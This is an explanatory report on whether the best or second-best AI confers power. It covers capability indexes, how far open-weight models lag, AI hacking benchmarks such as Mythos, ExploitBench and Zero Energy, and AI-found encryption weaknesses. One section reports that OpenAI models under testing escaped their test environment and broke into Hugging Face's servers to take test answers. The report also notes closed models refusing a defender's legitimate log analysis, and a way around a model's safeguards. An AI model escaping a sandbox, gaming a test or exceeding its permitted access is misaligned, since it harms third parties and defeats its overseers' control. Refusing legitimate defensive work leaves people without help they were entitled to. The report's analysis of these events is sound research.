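# Whether the Second-Best AI Still Confers Power: Relative and Absolute Capability

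## The claim that power goes to whoever has the best AI

An AI system's absolute capability is what it can do regardless of what other systems can do, such as translating a contract, finding a flaw in a program, or steering a drone to a target. Its relative capability is how it compares with a rival's system. If both systems improve by the same amount, their absolute capability rises but their relative capability stays the same.

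Governments and AI companies often reason as though relative capability matters most. On this view, power will go to whoever directs the frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, and everyone else will have to accept the leader's terms. This belief underlies export controls on computer chips and the argument that a country cannot risk slowing down for safety. If it is right, the second-best AI is worth little to its owner, but if absolute capability matters more, that owner gets most of what the leader gets, some months later.

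### The strong form of the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a superiority in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. A country can be the richest and best-armed on Earth without coming close to that. The EA Forum's topic entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on what everyone else has, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require being safe from anything one's enemies could do later, not just being able to destroy them.

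Readers of Bostrom's book looked for a historical example in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. One proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men with better technology defeated a state of millions. Others answered that European diseases and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. This weakens the parallel, because the technological gap was far wider than any between two AI developers today and still may not have been enough alone.

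*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses proponents' statements to reconstruct the argument that a small lead in AI could grow into world domination, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. The pace of progress will then depend on how good one's present systems are, so whoever is slightly ahead will pull further ahead. The leader will use its wider lead to develop new weapons and defences, until it can easily disarm its rivals and stop their AI programmes for good.

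Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this claim in 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He draws on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far better than any human expert, to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI would then give about the same military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He thinks this would probably be enough even against an enemy's nuclear weapons.

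People often quote Aschenbrenner's stronger statement that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", but he made it conditional on a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which a few months separate AI at roughly human level from AI well beyond it. Without that condition, a century of military progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, far less than the gap between the coalition and Iraq. For three months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run at 80 times the normal speed. In an intelligence explosion, he imagines the leader using its first superintelligent systems at once, for example to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, before anybody has time to build new weapons in quantity. The claim about months therefore depends on how fast AI research can speed itself up.

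Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, applies the claim to the US and China. Anthropic wants the US and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and in May 2026 it estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". Its main reason for wanting a lead is political. It expects the countries that build the most advanced AI to shape the rules for its use, and it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such systems to automate repression. Its military reason is that a state that controls a model with a new skill in targeting or finding software flaws can deploy that skill within weeks. The company expects the lead to come from computing power, where China is much further behind than it is in models.

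This is a more modest claim than Aschenbrenner's. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won. It considers model quality the most important part of the competition, but accepts that China could make up for worse models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad. In the paper's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", and Anthropic describes this as neck and neck, with democracies getting no security advantage from AI. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought a lead of a few months might be decisive. Both could be right if they are assuming different speeds of progress, though Anthropic also expects progress to accelerate. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and would gain commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

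### Where the critics disagree

The most direct reply comes from *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) The paper divides AI progress into levels of capability. People who want to race seem to assume that at some point a lead of one level is enough to dominate a rival, but perhaps it never is. Dominance might take level 30 against an opponent at level 15. In that case, reaching any particular level first is worth much less than it seems, and what matters is whether anyone can get 15 levels ahead.

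Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that power goes to whoever has the best AI, for several practical reasons. Advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. A follower can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. It can also steal the leader's model, since AI companies reach only about level two or three on a five-level security scale whose top level means withstanding the best-resourced state hackers. And a state that expected to lose everything could sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and consider it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons, which have to be manufactured.

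They concede that none of this is conclusive. Better AI might find more efficient ways to train AI, and the lead could then widen faster than followers can copy. They reply that such a fast process would also raise the risk of people losing control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. That is a good reason to fear a race, but it does not show that the leader's systems would be only a little better than the rest.

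The case for racing to build the best AI depends on how much the winner would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a game between two states. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these scores, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. They then lower the 2 to a 1 to account for the dangers of a race, and the 4 to a 3 because it is doubtful that the winner would achieve dominance. A state now gains nothing by racing against one that holds back, but it still never does worse by racing. Their case against racing therefore depends on a further argument, that holding back makes a state's rival more likely to do the same.

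An older objection is about size. In the comments under Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if AI made it 1,000 times as productive. The leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller productivity gain to match those militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Amadori and colleagues found a wider group of experts who expect AI to take over many human tasks without ever giving one country the means to prevail over all the others.

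### How capability turns into results

Proponents and critics mostly argue about superintelligence, which does not exist yet. The same disagreement comes up wherever people use AI today, and there it helps to ask how a little more capability changes the result, which it can do in roughly three ways.

Some tasks have a fixed threshold. A system either finds the way into a locked program or it doesn't, and the difficulty of the lock has nothing to do with what other systems can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped curve to each of many standard tests, showing the score to expect from a model of a given general capability. The usual equation for such a curve is

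success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the task and k is the steepness of the curve. Take a steep curve, with k = 1. A model three points below the difficulty succeeds 5 percent of the time, and a model three points above it 95 percent. With k = 0.1, the same six points raise the success rate only from 43 to 57 percent. On a steep curve, then, a modest lead can separate near-certain failure from regular success, which is a threshold effect. The leader has something that nobody else has, until the follower crosses the same line. After that the follower can do the task too, however much further the leader has gone.

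Elsewhere, capability has diminishing returns. Suppose that every doubling of capability adds the same amount to the result. An extra 10 percent of capability then improves the result by about 14 percent for a system that has doubled once from its starting point, but by only about 1.4 percent for one that has doubled ten times. A person who wants a clear summary of a letter will hardly notice which of two very good models wrote it.

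In a contest, the result depends on beating somebody else. Economists have a standard formula for this:

A's chance of winning = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

A and B are the strengths of the two sides, and m is how strongly the outcome depends on strength. Luck and other circumstances matter a lot when m is low, while the stronger side nearly always wins when m is high. The table shows A's chance of winning for three sizes of edge.

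| A's edge over B | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| 10 percent | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| 100 percent | 67% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A 10 percent edge can therefore be nearly worthless or nearly decisive, depending on m. If both sides double their strength, nothing in the table changes, because the results depend only on relative capability.

Repetition can have the same effect as a high m. A side that wins 52.4 percent of single rounds (a 10 percent edge at m = 1) has about a 68 percent chance of winning most of 101 independent rounds, and about a 93 percent chance over 1,001. A commenter under Grace's post described a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program rated about 3050, played the best program of 2014, rated 3290. Both programs were stronger than any human player. By the usual rating formula, the newer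 program should have taken about 80 percent of the points if Naroditsky added nothing to the older program's play. It won by 3.5 to 0.5.

Real situations often mix these types. Finding a flaw in a program is a threshold task, but it is also a contest when an attacker is looking for the same flaw. Much of the argument between Aschenbrenner and his critics is in effect about the value of m in a war between states, and how large the ratio of A to B could get before the weaker side reacts.

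### How far behind the second-best is

"Second-best" can mean the second-ranked company, the second-ranked country, or the best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A business choosing a supplier cares about companies, a defence ministry cares about countries, and someone worried about criminals and small states cares about open-weight models.

Comparing models' general capability requires a common scale, and any single test soon stops distinguishing between models because they get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines 41 tests. Epoch AI estimates the tests' relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch AI, the top score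 has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, compared with about 6 points a year before then.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 on November 9, 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record has passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate, but by November 17 Epoch rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. The average rate of progress is therefore a poor guide to how soon a rival with a nearly finished model will catch up.

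The leader also sometimes differs between indexes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a rival to Epoch's index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra, the model that held Epoch's record until November. Amadori and colleagues quote a prediction in an old Anthropic pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later rounds. Those rounds have yet to come, but there is little sign so far of a lead that large.

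*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the most recent work to measure how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, while the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

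Kimi is a Chinese open-weight model, so China's best model is at most 93 days behind on this measure. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have started to keep their best models to themselves, so the gap may be smaller.

The 93 days look backwards, however. They measure how long ago the leader was where Kimi is now, which is not the time Kimi's makers will need to reach 368. Between June and the start of September the top score on this index rose by roughly 14 points, and by November it had risen by about 31 more. At the summer's pace, 31 points would take some six months. The count also grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model; it was 64 when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. (And the scores of 368 and 337 do not belong in the contest formula as A and B. An index score is not a strength in any particular contest.)

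Other estimates run longer. A report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, puts the gap at about four months, and some go up to nine. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of index. Applying Raschka's method to Epoch AI's scores and release dates gives quite different lags for the same models:

| Open-weight model | Days behind, by Raschka's count | Days behind, from Epoch AI's scores |
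|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 | 133 |

The Llama row shows how easily these lags can change. On Epoch's scale, Llama scored 128.97 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released 71 days earlier, scored 128.80. If Llama had scored a fifth of a point lower, it would have fallen below GPT-4o and its lag would have more than doubled. Epoch's margin of error is much larger. Its 90 percent range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and five points is more than four months of normal progress. The lag also depends on which follower is chosen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 came out in the same week of April 2026, but on Epoch's scores DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 260 days behind and Kimi K2.6 was 153.

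A single number also hides differences between skills. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the scale into four axes. Two of these are scientific knowledge, where models have passed every group of humans in the comparison, and fluid intelligence, where human experts still lead. A follower can be close to the leader on one axis and far behind on another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates the gap in hacking skills separately.

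Finally, all these counts start on the day the public could first use a model, but companies have their models earlier than that and hold some back. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison sooner with private models, so the true lead over models anyone can download is probably longer than 93 days. It is harder to tell whether the counts understate or overstate the lead between two companies, or between the US and China, because the follower may have unreleased models too.

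## Claude Mythos and the search for software flaws

Anthropic used its clear lead in AI to strengthen computer security. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided against a general release. Instead it gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of technology companies that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. According to Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models. It also promised $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

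A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers never intended. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the makers don't know about, so no fix exists. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was 17 years old and gave an attacker complete control of some machines running FreeBSD, a related system. Mythos wrote the exploit for the FreeBSD flaw without human help.

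Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for hacking. It attributed the skill to general progress in programming and reasoning, which suggests that other companies' models will also gain it as they improve at programming. Anthropic expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but feared that attackers could benefit more at first if AI companies released them carelessly. Glasswing was its attempt to give defenders time to fix the flaws Mythos could find before attackers had an equally capable model.

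### How soon GPT-5.5 caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and was available to the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on expert-level hacking tasks. Gentic news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent, Mythos 68.6 percent, and the earlier GPT-5.4 52.4 percent. AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2.

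These figures understate Mythos a little, because AISI had started with an early version of it. A later version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports, and became the first model to get through a simulated industrial control system. (The same report credits GPT-5.5 with 3 network completions, not 2.)

The gap was much wider in writing exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It records how far the model gets towards full control of the program. Mythos gained full control on 16 to 18 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. The security company XBOW also rated Mythos well ahead at finding flaws by reading source code, though it thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most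 work. Within weeks, Anthropic had lost most of its lead in attacking weakly defended networks, but it was still well ahead in the skill that had led it to hold the model back.

### Whether small models could find the same flaws

If cheap models that anyone can download could do what Mythos did, restricting Mythos would protect nobody. Fort, who works for the security company AISLE, tested this within two days of the announcement. He cut out the pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave each piece to small models in a single request. For the FreeBSD flaw, he also told the models what the code was for and which part of its input came from the network. All eight models detected the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For the subtler OpenBSD flaw, his request pointed to the kind of arithmetic that could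 go wrong. One of the eight models recovered the whole flaw, and another described the code as robust.

A reader then gave the repaired FreeBSD code to one of the small models, which reported a flaw there as well. Fort repeated this check with six models, running each three times on each version of the code. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b got every run right. At those rates, a report multiplies the odds that code is flawed by only 1.5. If one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, about 1.5 in a thousand of the functions reported as flawed would have one. The models might do better on ordinary code, which looks less like the flawed version than the repaired code does. Even so, reporting a flaw in the flawed code is weak evidence of a model's skill if it also reports one in the repaired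 code.

Fort concludes that the advantage in this field comes from "the system, not the model", meaning the software and expertise around the model that choose which code to examine, check the findings and write the repairs. AISLE sells such a system, designed to work with any company's models, so it would lose business if customers came to believe that only a restricted model could do the job. Fort acknowledges that his experiments don't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. The models described how an exploit might work, but nobody ran what they proposed.

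Another security company, Semgrep, gave models less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each of two flaws and asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and two were models Semgrep counts as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus). Each model made eight attempts at each flaw, for a total of 80. No attempt produced a complete and correct account. In three, the model named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the flaw. In another 18, it mentioned the right function but put a different problem first.

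The researchers then showed the models only the function that contained the flaw. The three closed models now recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts, and Qwen did so in seven of eight. The OpenBSD flaw was still hard to identify. Opus described it completely in one of eight attempts, and Gemini missed it every time.

The two companies' results are more compatible than their conclusions. Many models can see a fairly plain flaw in a short piece of code, but few can find it in a long file, so searching was a large part of what Mythos added. Semgrep's test doesn't show that open-weight models were especially weak, because the best models on public sale also failed on whole files. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos under the same conditions, so its test doesn't show how often Mythos would have succeeded in eight attempts. Semgrep recommends letting conventional software pick out suspicious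 places before a model looks at them, and it has an interest in this approach because it sells tools that scan code. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw in much this way with cheaper models, but did not report doing the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

Results from real projects are also mixed. In May, Mythos examined the code of curl, a small data-transfer program that a huge number of other products rely on, and found one minor vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, dismissed the model as a marketing success. Firefox's developers, by contrast, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and credited 271 of them to Mythos.

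The difference probably has more to do with the programs than with the model. Curl does a narrow job, and its developers had already checked it with every major AI tool. A browser is far larger and gives attackers many more ways in. A better model adds little where earlier searches have left few flaws to find, so the curl result doesn't show how good the model is.

### The official measurements

Governments wanted to know how soon models without safeguards would gain hacking skills like these. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the same backward-looking method as Raschka. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven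 months older. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed.

Both of those Claude models came out before Mythos, however, and AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. The institute treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release and users can remove its safeguards. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, so a user of the weaker model can make many more attempts on the same budget.

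A month later Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested it on ExploitBench and the simulated company network. They published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table also includes the average exploit scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

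| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full control, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| ExploitBench: average score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Network: average steps reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network: completed attacks, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The top row makes Kimi K3 look useless, while the third row makes it look more than half as good as the leaders. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The top row counts only full control, the highest level of success, so a model that gets most of the way there receives no credit. The average score on the same 41 tasks includes partial success, and on that measure Kimi K3 gets a bit over two-fifths of the leaders' result. The network test shows the same contrast. Kimi K3 gets 60 percent as far as the leaders when measured in steps, but it completes attacks only about a sixth as often.

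A simple calculation shows how a small difference in skill can lead to a difference this large in results. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps and stops at its first failure. With a 93 percent chance per step, it finishes the whole attack about one time in ten and completes 12 steps on average. With a 98.7 percent chance, less than six percentage points higher, it finishes about two times in three and averages 26 steps. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the actual averages are somewhat higher, but the pattern is similar.

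Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 also doesn't mean that it could never gain full control. If the tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeded 7 percent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 41. GPT-5.5, one of the two best hacking models in April, had gained full control on only one or two of the same tasks, so Kimi K3 was not far behind where the second-best closed model had been three months before. ExploitBench happened to measure a skill that the leading models had only just acquired.

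The Decoder suggests another reason for Kimi K3's weakness. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn programming and general knowledge but few exploits. The safeguards would then have slowed down a follower as well as criminals. But this explanation depends on Kratsios's accusation being right, and a threshold effect could explain the same scores without distillation.

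By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, as Sarah Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It scored 39 percent when OpenAI used a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model was evidently much less reliable on flaws that had only recently become known.

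### The intrusion at Hugging Face

People often cite an incident from July 2026 as evidence that a weaker AI can hold off a stronger one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data sets, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had done it while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with most safeguards off. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test.

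Hugging Face detected the intruders and stopped them, as OpenAI confirms. The Decoder wrote that Hugging Face "fended off the attack" with real effort and the use of open-weight models. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that by the time the company stopped them, the intruders had spent a weekend moving through several internal systems and had reached some data sets and credentials. OpenAI says its models took test solutions directly from Hugging Face's database, so they appear to have achieved their aim.

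The open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used mainly after the attack had been discovered. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders and needed to know what they had touched. GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct this in hours instead of the usual days. An automated system that uses language models had first detected the attack, but Hugging Face doesn't name those models. Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), published in *Fortune*, describes GLM-5.2 as the tool that detected the attack, which goes further than the company's own account.

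The defenders controlled the machines, so they could close the flaw, rebuild the affected systems and cancel the stolen credentials. They needed AI only to read a long log quickly and accurately, and GLM-5.2 was good enough for that. The outcome hardly depended on how GLM-5.2 compared with other models, so the incident doesn't show a weaker model beating stronger ones in a contest.

Hugging Face had first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A better model that refuses the task is less useful to a defender than a weaker one running on the defender's own computers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, and he has long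 opposed restrictions on them. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access.

### What defenders can do with a lead of months

A frontier model shortens the time it takes to find a flaw and write the repair. Somebody still has to install the repair on every affected machine, and how quickly they do so determines how much defenders gain from having the model first. Suppose that defenders find a flaw and write the repair as soon as a new model appears, and that attackers get an equally good model four to seven months later. An organisation that installs the repair within a month is protected from that flaw before attackers get their model. One that takes a year is exposed for five to eight months.

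Its position may be even worse, because a published repair shows which code was faulty. Weaker models lacked this information in the AISLE and Semgrep tests, but many could recognise at least the plainer flaw when given the right function. An attacker targeting unrepaired machines therefore needs only enough absolute capability to exploit a known flaw, and a model far weaker than the one that found it may be enough. Defenders' use of the best AI can even add to a slow organisation's risk by bringing more flaws to light.

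Software makers have used their head start to fix flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand in October alone. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, which could mean that the head start was working, that attackers were slow to adopt the new tools, or that their attacks had gone unnoticed. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects an unprecedented rise within months. He thinks the danger comes from old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find these weaknesses.

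Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is still in dispute. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, thinks attackers have the easier job. An attacking AI gets a clear signal, because the exploit either works or fails, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defending AI has no such signal and works on systems that people are using. If it installs a faulty repair or blocks the wrong connection, it can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A human therefore has to approve each step, a delay that attackers don't face.

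Chismon's argument applies mostly to the organisations that run software. The companies that write it can test a repair on their own machines before releasing it, and the Firefox figures suggest that they can repair a very large number of flaws in a month. They also have an advantage over attackers because each repair removes a flaw for everyone who installs the update. If developers could repair every flaw that a model of a given strength can find, attackers with an equal or weaker model would find none left.

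Curl shows the risk of relying on this. After its developers repaired the flaw that Mythos found, AISLE's system examined the new version and found six that Mythos had missed. One pass with the best model hadn't found every flaw, even in a small and well-checked program. New code also brings new flaws, so developers have to repeat the search.

Estimates of the lead also assume that attackers can't use the leader's model, but safeguards only partly prevent this, and a criminal who gets past a public model's safeguards has no lag. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent. In June, the US government temporarily blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 because of reports of a way around its safeguards.

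### Zero Energy

Most simulated networks, including The Last Ones, contain a weak route that their designers planted for models to find. AISI worked for five months with the security firm SpecterOps on a harder one, Zero Energy, which follows many recommended security practices and has no planted route. The NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the network to hold for a lot longer.

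GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. For an attacker who only wants to get in, the two models differ only in time and money. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released only a few months apart, is the one that matters to that attacker.

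On shorter tasks those two models had looked fairly similar. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the newer model scored 100 percent on single tasks in network attacks, against 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent against 85 in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They were nearly equal at avoiding detection, at 52 and 51 percent. These modest differences seem to have compounded over a long attack until one model always succeeded and the other never did.

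AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which members of the public can't do. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, so their middling results at avoiding detection may not have hurt their performance. A setup error also gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. In Irregular's own tests, GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, so strong defences still stopped the model in September.

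Zero Energy suggests that repairing known flaws won't be enough, since the models found routes that the designers didn't know about. It also gives a rough date for the next group of attackers, since an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027 if such models stay four to seven months behind. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advises exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours.

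## The encryption weaknesses found in 2026

In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. Software makers can repair the flaws AI finds in their programs one at a time, but an update to one program can't repair these weaknesses, because a huge number of programs rely on the same mathematics.

### What public-key encryption protects

Two people who share a secret key can encrypt their messages with it, but a browser and a bank's website that have never been in contact don't share one. If one sent a key to the other, anyone listening on the network could copy it. Public-key encryption solves this problem with a pair of keys. The bank publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the private key that decrypts it. In practice, the browser and the website use public-key methods to agree on a shared secret key, then encrypt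 everything else with that.

Digital signatures use similar mathematics. The owner of a private key signs a payment or a software update, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Bank logins, phone calls and electricity grids depend on cryptography, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

Anybody could in principle work out the private key from the public one, but the calculation would take far too long. RSA, one of the two main families of public-key methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 53 by 61 is quicker than finding the two prime numbers whose product is 3,233. No published method could factor a number of about 600 digits within a lifetime on any existing computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main family, relies on a different problem. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard.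 Mathematicians trust that both are because decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed, which Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, considers a shaky foundation.

A faster method of solving a mathematical problem would weaken every encryption system that relies on it, however carefully its makers had written the software. A bank, a messaging app and a foreign ministry that relied on the same problem would all have to replace their encryption.

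### The warnings of December 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes for the US government and helps protect the government's own communications. On December 2, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call.

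The government had known for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA also wanted only a small team working closely with the agency to do any further research, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

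VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, but Reuters later reported that all three had. Anthropic paused in October and Google in November, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the Reuters report in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*.

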